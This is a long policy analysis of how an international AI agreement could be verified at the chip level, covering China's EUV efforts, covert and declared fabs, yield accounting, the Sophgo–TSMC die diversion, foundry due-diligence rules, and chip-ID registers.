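Sales records from ASML and other foreign suppliers would not include any machine that a Chinese company builds for a Chinese fab. China has been trying to build an EUV machine for years, largely in secret. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip.

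The main difficulty was the optics. EUV machines focus light with mirrors that take the German company Zeiss months to make, and the researchers struggled to obtain anything comparable. They got other parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying second-hand. Reuters' sources also said the prototype used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

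In October 2026 the machine had still not produced a working chip, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. That month Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said publicly that China was developing EUV equipment, but he gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A start-up called Langdao Silex also showed a prototype light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, compared with the roughly 500 watts that commercial machines need.

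The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. The experts also suspect that some of the publicity is meant to attract funding or to persuade Western governments that export controls are pointless.

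The forecasts are partly about different milestones. A prototype might print a working chip by 2030 and still be far from commercial use in 2036. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. China, however, has the advantage of copying a design that works.

A state hiding a fab could put up with a machine that no company would buy, so a verifier can't wait until a machine is commercially viable. If printing speed rises in proportion to the power of the light, a 15-watt machine would run at 3 per cent of the speed of a 500-watt one. If the 500-watt machine printed 200 wafers an hour, the 15-watt machine would print six, or 3,000 wafer exposures in a 500-hour month. With ten EUV layers per wafer, the fab could complete those layers on 300 wafers a month. At 38 good dies per wafer, it would make about 137,000 dies a year.

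Langdao's equipment could not do this because it is only a light source. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, citing Tom's Hardware, notes that the company seems to have measured the 15 watts at the source. ASML measures further along, after some light has been lost. But even a complete machine with poor output would be missing from a register that covered only ASML's machines.

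Chinese-made immersion machines are a more immediate gap. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Potkin, names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. A day earlier, The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that an unnamed company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with deliveries to SMIC and CXMT among others. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts cautioned that building a handful of machines is very different from running them reliably over thousands of wafers.

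Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. It has existed since August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and a registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Corporate and recruitment records list it at the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng, a start-up that began testing a prototype immersion lithography machine in 2025. An outsider could have found Aishengna in those records, but only if they had a reason to look for it.

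For a register to cover such machines, states would have to declare their toolmakers too. Inspectors would record each machine as it left the factory, and would need some way to look for undeclared toolmakers. Lithography is the easiest place to start. James describes Chinese makers as much further ahead in machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them than in lithography, so foreign suppliers' records would cover a shrinking share of those machines.

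### What a fab gives away

If a state obtains the machines unnoticed, a verifier has to look for the building. A chip factory has several physical signatures, but other kinds of industrial plants share nearly all of them.

| Signature | Where a verifier could look | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large cleanroom building | Satellite images, especially during construction | Flat-screen, solar and drug factories |
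| High, steady power use | Substations, utility records | Smelters, paper mills, chemical works, data centres |
| Water purification and waste treatment | Satellite images, utility records | Flat-screen and chemical works |
| Gas plants and storage tanks | Satellite images, gas suppliers' records | Steelworks, flat-screen factories |
| Specialised staff | Job advertisements, patents, informants | Lawful chip plants nearby |
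| Heavy, delicate deliveries | Machine makers' and customs records | Expansion of a declared fab |

A foreign government can use satellites without asking, and can follow a site from the first foundations. Satellites are better at finding large industrial plants than at telling one kind from another. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how small a data centre can be before satellites miss it, but don't do this for fabs. They list fabs among the ordinary industrial plants that draw power around the clock, so electricity records would at best produce a list of sites to investigate. Getting those records usually requires the utility's cooperation, and so in practice the state's.

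Informants can describe what happens indoors. A fab needs engineers, technicians, builders and maintenance crews, and any of them might talk. In Shenzhen, the EUV project gave recruits identity cards in false names and told them that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building, or even that they were there. Two people still described the project to Reuters, but the report on the six-year programme appeared most of a year after the prototype first worked.

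Finished chips can also reveal a fab. Analysts who took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 found that SMIC had made its processor on a 7 nm-class process without EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. They could do this because Huawei sold the phone in shops. Outsiders couldn't buy chips from a covert fab that supplied only a covert data centre.

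A challenge inspection could resolve questions that the other methods could not, provided that inspectors had the right to enter. A register of machines would make the inspection less intrusive. An unlisted lithography machine would be a violation whatever it was making, so inspectors could check each machine's serial number without examining wafers or process recipes, and the owner could cover most of the production line. Inspectors would need a closer look if a state had declared the fab but lied about its products, because serial numbers would not show what a listed machine had been printing.

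Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections. In their scheme, though, these inspections check sites already under monitoring and are not among the methods for finding hidden ones.

### Three plants in Guanlan

The Financial Times combined several of these methods in Shenzhen, and reported in May 2025 that Huawei was behind three chip-industry plants in the city's Guanlan district. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* describes how the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025. Construction had begun in 2022, and by April 2025 there were three large complexes.

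The images showed where the plants were, how big they were and how fast they had been built. Nearly everything else came from the newspaper's reporters, who visited the area and spoke to people with knowledge of the sites. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, these people said that Huawei operated one of the plants and would make 7 nm phone and AI processors there.

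On paper, the other two plants belonged to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory. Yet all three complexes had the same distinctive style. An analyst with only the photographs might have guessed that they were connected, but would have had little basis for saying which one made AI processors.

Accounts of the same newspaper report differ on whether the Huawei plant was running. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says construction was nearly finished but full operation was at least a year off, partly because the plant would rely on untested Chinese machines. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says the plant was already making 7 nm chips. One of them may have summarised the report incorrectly, or the plant may have begun trial runs. A photograph of a finished building would not show whether the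 plant was running.

Sources also disagree about PXW, the listed chipmaker across the street from Pengjin. Patel and colleagues call it a producer of advanced logic chips, while TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, puts it among Huawei's makers of older logic chips. PXW may make both, or its output may have changed. Two groups of careful outsiders have known for some time where this fab is, but their descriptions of its output would put it on different sides of a treaty's rules.

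Guanlan was also an easy case in some respects. The plants stood in the open near Huawei's headquarters, and SiCarrier showed around 30 of its machines at a trade fair in Shanghai two months before the report. A state hiding a fab from inspectors would presumably be more careful. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to identify a fab's products than of how well satellites would find a hidden fab.

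### Could a state build a fab in secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too complex and too big to build. They expect this to hold for the coming years. Their paper gives the argument in a few sentences, without working out how large the smallest useful fab would be. Taken together with the controls they assume elsewhere, it depends on four premises:

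1. The chips that matter require the most advanced production, which only a few suppliers make possible.
2. Those suppliers won't sell machines to a covert fab, directly or through others.
3. The state can't make substitutes for the machines itself.
4. A fab able to make the chips would be too large to hide.

The main challenge to the idea that AI chips need the best machines is that older processes can also make them. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers of the main die for Huawei's Ascend 910B on processes they class as 7 and 6 nm, without EUV. SMIC has since come closer to the density of 5 nm chips through multiple patterning, in which a fab splits a fine layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another.

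Using several immersion exposures in place of one EUV exposure can cost more. Chris Mack, a lithography expert at Fractilia, told Tom's Hardware that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that four cost more. Each extra exposure also has to line up with everything beneath it. If ten layers each need four exposures instead of one, and each of the 30 extra exposures spoils 1 per cent of the dies, the fab loses about a quarter of its output. Designers can leave wider gaps to avoid errors, but this makes the dies bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

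A company might give up at that point, but a government that wanted secret chips could afford to continue. If only 20 per cent of dies worked, the 1,000-wafer plant would still make about 12,600 working H100-sized dies a month and reach 100,000 in eight months. They would be slower than the best chips, so the state would need more of them and more electricity. The first premise is therefore sound if "frontier" means the performance of Nvidia's latest products. It is much weaker for a treaty limiting total computing power, since enough older chips would also exceed the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten partly allow for this by saying that covert fabs become feasible as the amount of computing power that matters falls.

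The supply of machines depends on when controls begin. An agreement could stop future sales, but Chinese fabs already own many immersion machines. China still accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin. A state could omit some of these machines from its first declaration, as it could with chips. Suppliers' old sales records would be the best defence, because they exist whether or not the state reports the machines. A small country with no chip industry would have no such stock, so the second premise looks strong in its case.

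Making substitutes is the hardest part, at least for EUV lithography. Only China is known to be close to having an alternative to foreign lithography, and its EUV prototype has taken a six-year state programme involving thousands of engineers. AI could change this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) raises the speculative possibility of a new way to make AI chips without a huge fab, but thinks it unlikely in the near term because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

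AI systems might make a difference sooner by helping engineers with existing methods, for example by suggesting process settings, searching for the causes of defects or working out how a dismantled part functions. The time saved would be limited, because mirrors would still take months to polish and test wafers would still take weeks to process. The effect on secrecy could be more important. Reuters' sources thought that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without its former engineers, whom China had to recruit abroad with large bonuses. If AI systems could supply some of these engineers' knowledge, a secret project would need fewer such recruits, and a verifier would have fewer potential informants. There is no public evidence yet that a fab project has used AI in this way.

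Wafers take up little room, so a fab's minimum size depends on the smallest set of machines that can carry a wafer through every step, plus the cleanroom, water and gas they require. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab would be bigger and easier to find than the data centres its chips would go to, so a verifier would fail to find hidden data centres before it failed to find a hidden fab. That is plausible if both are unmarked buildings in the countryside. But a fab could operate openly as a maker of power electronics or car chips, in which case its size would not be suspicious. It could also stop production once it had made enough chips, whereas a data centre must keep drawing power for as long as it is useful.

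Hiding a factory is much easier if the state shelters it. The state keeps the land registry, runs or regulates the utilities, controls the airspace and can classify the whole project, as China did in Shenzhen. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and sovereignty obstacles, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions matter more for this premise than for the rest. Without the state's help, a verifier would have only satellites, foreign suppliers' records and any informants it could reach.

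The claim therefore holds best for a country that would have to import everything, and for chips that only EUV can make economically. It is least secure for China, which has its own chipmakers, a large stock of immersion machines, and dozens of lawful fabs that could keep another from being noticed. But China would also have to obtain HBM and advanced packaging in secret.

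## Counting what a declared factory really makes

A state that can't hide a fab could take chips from one that inspectors already visit, by under-reporting its output or running undeclared machines there. Either would be cheaper than building a secret fab, because the cleanroom, gas supply and engineers are already in place and wouldn't raise suspicion.

### Four checks inside the fence

Baker first proposes putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or on the power systems that feed them. A meter on a lithography machine could count exposure passes. If each wafer needs 90 passes, as in the earlier example of a fab without EUV, 900,000 passes a month mean about 10,000 wafers. Many fabs make several products, so the meter would also have to record which mask was in the machine to distinguish AI dies from phone processors.

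Power readings are much cruder. A lot of a fab's electricity goes to air filters, chillers and pumps that run regardless of how many wafers the fab processes, so a few per cent of extra output would hardly show.

Even simpler measures can put an upper limit on a fab's output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines. The limit would be loose. If each machine makes 100,000 exposures a month, a fab needs nine to process 10,000 wafers a month. A fab that owned twelve, to allow for breakdowns and growth, could process 13,333. At 41 good dies per wafer, the extra 3,333 wafers would yield about 137,000 dies a month without exceeding the limit.

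The second check is to compare a fab's purchase records with its reported output. A fab that buys 11,000 blank wafers a month and reports finishing 10,000 has to explain the other 1,000. Some will have broken or been used for testing, so this check is better at detecting large underreporting of wafers than small underreporting.

For the third check, inspectors compare the building with the owner's floor plans, as nuclear inspectors do. In a fab, they should trace the pipes, because a hidden machine still needs gas, purified water, exhaust and vacuum pumps. They would need to visit more than once, since an owner can put up a wall after they leave.

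The fourth check is a permanent watch on every exit and entrance. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips going out, and for machines, machine parts and building materials coming in. One precedent is START I, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Wasil and colleagues cite for its continuous monitoring of specific facilities. But that treaty covered long-range missiles and bombers, which are far larger than chips and so harder to smuggle out. An H100-sized die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 30,000 of them weigh roughly 44 kg. Guards would have to search bags, lorries and especially the waste, because scrap silicon routinely leaves a fab.

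Baker thinks four measures could together catch each type of cheating at least 90 per cent of the time: instruments on the machines, the combined searches for undeclared machines, spot checks of declared stocks and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed. This judgement is based on nuclear experience and may be too generous for fabs. Meters, purchase records and floor plans can show how many wafers a fab has processed, but not how many of the dies work. A fab that lies only about its yield uses exactly the wafers, chemicals and machine hours it declares.

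### The balance of dies

An inspector could try to catch that lie with a material balance, the comparison nuclear inspectors make for uranium:

unaccounted dies = (opening stock + production) − (shipments + scrap + closing stock)

Production here includes every candidate die, working or not. It equals the number of finished wafers multiplied by the number of candidate dies on each, so a verifier with good meters and a copy of the wafer layout would have a close estimate. Inspectors can count the dies in stock and compare shipments with what buyers say they received.

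That leaves scrap, which equals production multiplied by one minus the yield. Scrap is often a third or more of everything the fab makes, and the verifier would usually have to rely on the fab's own figure for it. Yield tends to rise as engineers learn to run a new process, and it differs between products, so last year's yield is a poor guide to this year's.

Designers sell dies with several dead cores, so requiring one more or one fewer working core also changes the yield, even though nothing on the wafer has changed.

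Outside estimates of yield would not help much. At 10,000 wafers a month and 63 candidate dies per wafer, Epoch AI's typical yield range of 50 to 85 per cent gives 315,000 to 535,500 working dies a month. The difference of 220,500 dies is far too large for a verifier worried about thousands of chips.

### An invented fab that lies by five points

In an invented example, a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month and declares a yield of 60 per cent when its true yield is 65 per cent.

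| Each month | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidate dies | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Working dies | 378,000 | 409,500 |
| Rejected dies | 252,000 | 220,500 |

The fab can hide 31,500 working dies a month, or 378,000 a year, by reporting them as scrap, and the balance in its records still comes to zero.

To test the declaration, the verifier needs its own estimate of the yield. Inspectors could get one by watching the fab test a random sample of dies. If dies failed independently of one another, a sample of about 2,300, which is only 36 or 37 wafers, would give a standard error of one percentage point. In practice, defects cluster on particular wafers and batches, so the inspectors would need a larger sample.

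One standard error in the verifier's estimate is 6,300 dies, or one percentage point of yield. To avoid accusing a fab over small estimation errors, the verifier might raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds three standard errors, or 18,900 dies. An honest fab would then set off the alarm about once in 740 months. With ten honest fabs tested monthly, that is about one false alarm every six years. A threshold of two standard errors would produce nearly three a year.

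The five-point lie would almost certainly trigger the alarm. A three-point lie would fall exactly on the threshold and trigger it about half the time. A one-point lie would hide 6,300 dies and have roughly a 2 per cent chance of being caught in any one month.

Over a year, the result depends on whether the verifier's monthly errors are independent. If they are, high and low estimates partly cancel, and the total uncertainty grows only with the square root of the number of months. The alarm level for the year is then 18,900 × √12, or about 65,000 dies. A one-point lie hides 75,600 dies over the year, so the annual accounts would more likely than not reveal it.

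If the errors are systematic, they do not cancel from month to month. A test bench that fails slightly too many dies in January will do the same in December, so the alarm level for the year is 18,900 × 12, or about 227,000 dies, nearly 5 per cent of the fab's working output. Testing more wafers on the same bench would not lower the alarm level.

A cheating fab would try to create systematic errors. It could steer inspectors towards its worst batches, set the test limits a little too tight, or keep its best machine for wafers that nobody will sample. The verifier could choose the wafers itself and bring its own test equipment, but it would be safer to plan for the larger figure.

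### Counting the rejects one by one

The verifier can avoid estimating yield if it counts every rejected die and watches the fab destroy it. In the example, the fab claims 252,000 rejects a month but has only 220,500. To match its claim, it would have to find another 31,500 dies to destroy. If it used working dies, it would destroy all the ones it meant to hide.

The remaining error would come from miscounting. If the counter missed one reject in every thousand, it would miss about 220 a month. Even if every mistake went the same way, they would add up to about 2,600 dies a year, compared with 227,000 when the verifier relied on an estimate of yield.

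Counting the rejects also guards against a fab that reports its yield truthfully but diverts rejected dies. A rejected die may still have most of its cores working. If a third of the true rejects could run at a reduced speed, the fab's scrap would include 73,500 usable dies a month, more than twice the number it could hide by understating its yield by five points. A company would not sell these dies under its own name, but a state short of chips might use them.

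The fab could cheat by crushing something else, such as blank silicon, dies from a cheaper product, or rejects that inspectors have already counted. Inspectors would need to check each die's pattern or electronic ID before it went into the crusher. Baker suggests using on-site inspectors and unattended cameras to monitor the destruction of old chips, and both would also work for rejects. Baker also suggests storing old chips until they are obsolete, which might appeal to a fab whose engineers want to keep failed dies to find out why they failed.

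Fabs often ship whole wafers, along with a map of the dies that failed, to a packaging plant that cuts the wafers up. Inspectors would have to follow those wafers to the plant and count the dies there.

### Three million dies for the wrong customer

Even a perfect balance would have missed the largest known leak of AI dies from a declared fab. TSMC made the dies and shipped them to a paying customer that lied about whose they were. Nothing suggests that TSMC left any of them out of its books.

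Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, so it could not order the dies itself. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, says that Huawei gave the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, which passed the blueprints to TSMC as its own. The design was for the main computing die of Huawei's Ascend 910 series of AI processors. Sophgo appeared to be an ordinary customer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes it as an ally of the cryptocurrency-hardware supplier Bitmain.

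Lennart Heim, a researcher who follows Chinese AI, estimated that TSMC made almost 3 million dies matching the design, and that they probably ended up with Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says the wafers were worth roughly $500 million and were delivered in 2023 and 2024. The two figures are compatible. If each wafer yielded 60 good dies, a number chosen for illustration, 3 million dies would take 50,000 wafers. Each wafer would then cost $10,000, which is believable for a process older than the 5 nm family, which Epoch AI prices at $17,500 a wafer.

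Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* China gives a lower estimate of around 2 million dies, enough for a million processors with two dies each. The hidden plant imagined earlier, finishing 1,000 wafers a month, would still need more than four years to make that many, and more than six to make 3 million.

TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B in the autumn of 2024 and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal (2025), which reprints Reuters. Nobody had found the leak by checking the fab. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, but Huawei may already have had most of the dies by that time. The discovery depended on somebody outside Huawei getting hold of a processor, which might never have happened if Huawei had kept them all in its own data centres.

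A verifier with the fab's sales records could have asked the design firm much earlier what happened to the dies. A firm that orders hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of large dies should be able to show the products they went into or the warehouse where they are stored. TSMC could have asked too, but a fab has less reason to press a customer who pays on time.

The main reason for TSMC to press harder is the threat of a fine. American rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip found* reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of that size or more. The US government had taken no official action at the time, and Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the case would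 end. The House Select Committee on China was still calling the penalty "potential" in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery.

A settlement can be well below the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives it had shipped to Huawei. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay about $136 million. But in February 2026 the chipmaking-equipment company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay the full maximum, $252.5 million, over machines that went to a restricted Chinese buyer and were worth about half that amount. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) calls that one of the largest penalties the agency has imposed. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC earned $10.08 billion from its 5 nm family in a single quarter.

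### The foundry due diligence rule

The US government also changed what fabs have to find out about their customers. On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the due diligence rule for foundries, which are fabs that make chips to other companies' designs.

Before the rule, a fab relied largely on the designer to say whether a chip was powerful enough to need a licence, and had trouble telling when the designer was lying. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the aim as giving fabs objective, bright-line tests, along with better vetting of new customers. The rule's presumption that logic chips made on a 16 or 14 nm process or finer are controlled originally left fabs three ways out:

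1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as "authorized", and it attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
2. The fab packages the chip itself in a permitted location and attests that the chip is under a limit on transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and gives the attestation.

The transistor limit is about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip contains HBM, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. An H100 has 80 billion. Counting transistors is useful because a fab can estimate the number from the die's area and the density of its process, without relying on the designer's claims. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, 30 billion would fill 300 mm², well under half the area of an H100's die.

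Packagers matter because a designer could split a large processor into several small dies, each of which looks harmless to the fab. The packager is the first company to see them together.

Approved designers are those on a list that BIS publishes. Authorized status was meant as a temporary measure for designers that were located in Taiwan or a close US ally and not headquartered in China. According to CSIS, these designers would all have to apply for approval after 13 April 2026. Fabs must vet each authorized designer. Under BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), they must also report to the agency on the chips they make for that designer, unless it is also on the approved list.

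Sophgo could not have used the first way out, because a Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorized. It would have needed a fab or an approved packager to vouch for the size of the finished chip. That is better than taking Sophgo's word, but the new system still relies on attestations, and BIS has to know when one is false. CSIS, in an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, thinks the rule greatly reduces the risk of false descriptions but doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce it.

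The rule's legal standing was also uncertain for much of its existence. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. A fab could have argued that it therefore no longer had a duty to investigate its customers. The House Select Committee on China asked BIS in August 2026 to settle the question. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule anyway.

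BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It keeps the presumption about advanced chips but removes some of the ways to overcome it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that their remaining options depend on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it is an interim rule open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

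The new rule targets the next company like Sophgo, which would probably not have a Chinese address. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule aims to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Designers in those countries had been able to move their orders quickly through approved packagers, and the rule sharply narrows that route. 이 expects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies to suffer.

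Some of the burden will fall on honest designers too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that companies headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so any that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

This kind of rule works on a fab that fears fines and wants to keep its access to American technology. It would not stop a fab that was helping its own government cheat. To check such a fab, a verifier would still need the meters, the gate and the count of rejects.

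### What the fab would have to reveal

Fabs have good commercial reasons to refuse those checks. Yield is among their most closely guarded figures, because rivals could learn from it how well a process is working and what each chip costs to make. Meters that record masks would reveal how much each customer has ordered. An expert who walked through the cleanroom with a list of machines could learn much about how the fab makes its finest layers.

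For governments, the same problem is one of security. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call it the transparency–security trade-off, because a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less safe. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have done their work without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but is unsure whether AI inspectors could do the same.

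Some of the access is easy to limit. Inspectors counting rejects at a crusher don't need to know a furnace's temperature or the recipe for an etching gas. A meter could report one total for each mask under a code number, without naming the customer. Searches at the gate are even less intrusive, at least in principle, because guards can check what leaves a building without entering it.

Yield is harder to protect because the most accurate check reveals it. If a fab has to disclose that it had 630,000 candidates and 220,500 rejects, a verifier can calculate the 65 per cent yield even if the fab refuses to state it.

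One answer would be to hide the numbers from the inspectors too. The wafer meters, reject counter and gate scanners could send their readings to a sealed device that calculates the balance and reports only the number of unaccounted dies. For the much more complex task of checking AI workloads, Harack and colleagues propose a similar system on a larger scale, in which a data centre that both sides have verified runs calculations on private data.

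Both sides would have to trust the device, so each would want to examine it before it was sealed, and inspectors would still have to check that the meters feeding it were accurate. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on what happens when the result isn't close to zero. A report of 20,000 unaccounted-for dies could mean theft, a broken counter or a batch of wafers still on its way to the packager, and inspectors could not tell which without seeing the figures the device was built to hide.

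## Following finished chips from factory to data centre

Chips that a fab has counted correctly can still go missing. They pass through several companies, often in several countries, before anyone switches them on, and each company keeps its own records.

### One chip's paper trail

After a fab tests a wafer of AI dies, it sends the wafer on for packaging. TSMC often does both the fabrication and the packaging, so a die can move between buildings without anyone outside the company recording it.

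The finished package goes to a company that builds servers, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, while others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. The resellers are mostly small firms scattered around the world, so this part of the supply chain is the hardest to follow.

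| Handover | Records a verifier could expect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fab to packaging plant | Wafer counts, map of failed dies | Often internal to one company |
| Packaging plant to server builder | Delivery papers, package serial numbers | May not show which die is in which package |
| Server builder to distributor or reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, shipping papers | Usually count servers and name only the next buyer |
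| Reseller to customer | Invoices, warehouse receiving logs | Many small firms hold them, under different laws |
| Customer's loading bay to server room | Inventory logs | American rules require them only of some data centres |

The American government has its own records of some of these shipments. Exporters must file details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS can compare the filing with licences and carriers' records. A server built in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia would not normally require such a filing.

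Sellers also have limited reason to look further down the chain. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is liable too, but American investigators may need its government's help to inspect its records. Because companies can forge papers or use other companies as fronts, Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

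### The number burned into the die

During wafer test, the fab burns a unique, permanent number called an electronic chip ID (ECID) into each die. According to Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. It identifies a chip better than any invoice, because an inspector can use it to trace the chip to its position on a particular wafer.

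The inspector reads it by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. This doesn't require opening the package, and the tools are cheap.

Changing the number is much harder. The fab writes it by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. If a blown fuse stands for 1, a forger could turn 0101 into 0111 by blowing another fuse, but not into 0010. To write any number they liked, they would have to strip off the packaging and rebuild the circuit with a focused beam of ions, one chip at a time. Laboratories can look for signs that someone has opened and resealed a package. Cankaya thinks they could also detect traces of the acids used, but found no published work demonstrating this.

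Cankaya also argues that TSMC almost certainly keeps a list of the IDs on every AI chip it has made, since fabs use them to trace defects. This is an inference from industry practice, but a reasonable one.

### Fingerprinting the production record

A list in TSMC's database is useful evidence only if nobody can secretly edit it. In August 2025 Taiwan detained three people, some of them TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2 nm process. Cankaya worries that insiders who can copy secrets could also delete chips from the records, and proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list.

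The fingerprint relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same one. Suppose the list contains only four chips, A, B, C and D. TSMC would build a structure called a Merkle tree:

1. Hash each chip's ID to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
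2. Hash *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
3. Hash *ab* and *cd* together to get the root.

TSMC would publish only the root. If an employee later deleted chip B or altered its ID, *b* would change, and so would *ab* and the root. Anyone who recalculated the root from the altered list would see that it didn't match the published one.

The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without showing the others. If inspectors find chip C in a data centre, TSMC gives them *d* and *ab*. They hash C's ID themselves, combine the result with *d* to get *cd*, combine that with *ab*, and compare the answer with the published root. For a list of a million chips, TSMC would supply only 20 hashes, because each step up the tree doubles the number of chips covered. TSMC would need to add a secret random number to each ID before hashing, because otherwise somebody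 given *d* could try likely lot and wafer numbers until one matched.

Publishing the root would make later changes to the list detectable, but it could not show that the list was complete. If TSMC had left out 10,000 chips before building the tree, the root would still match the false list. Cankaya considers this far-fetched because somebody would have had to make secret chips, and secure TSMC's silence, before governments had much reason to want such chips. That is a fair answer for chips already made, but it is less convincing for future production, when a state would know that verifiers were relying on the list.

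The numbering gives some protection against omissions. If the list includes wafers 1 to 11 and 13 to 25 from one lot, somebody has to explain why wafer 12 is missing. A chip whose ID is missing from the tree also proves an omission, but inspectors have to find the chip first. The list should include rejected dies too. The hypothetical fab that lied about its yield reported 31,500 working dies a month as scrap, and finding any of them running in a server would expose the lie.

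Even a complete list would not show where the chips went. For example, it would have included all the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, but not their destination. Cankaya favours TSMC as the record keeper because neither the United States nor China controls it, but China may not see a Taiwanese company that follows American export rules as neutral.

### Registers of owners

Later owners could continue the record. Cankaya cites work by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company adds a digital signature to a chip's ID when it hands the chip on. A central register could then hold the current owner and location of every chip.

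A verifier could find missing chips by comparing the fab's list with the register. Suppose the list has a million working AI chips, and the register accounts for 960,000, including those that owners have destroyed. The verifier would then know that 40,000 are missing, which ones they are and who last signed for each. This comparison would check whether every chip from a declared fab is accounted for, but it would miss chips from an undeclared fab, which would be in neither record.

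Someone also has to check that the registered chips are where their owners say they are. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that inspectors compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with a directory of owners. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners bring the chips to the inspectors instead. BIS would draw serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from another country in time.

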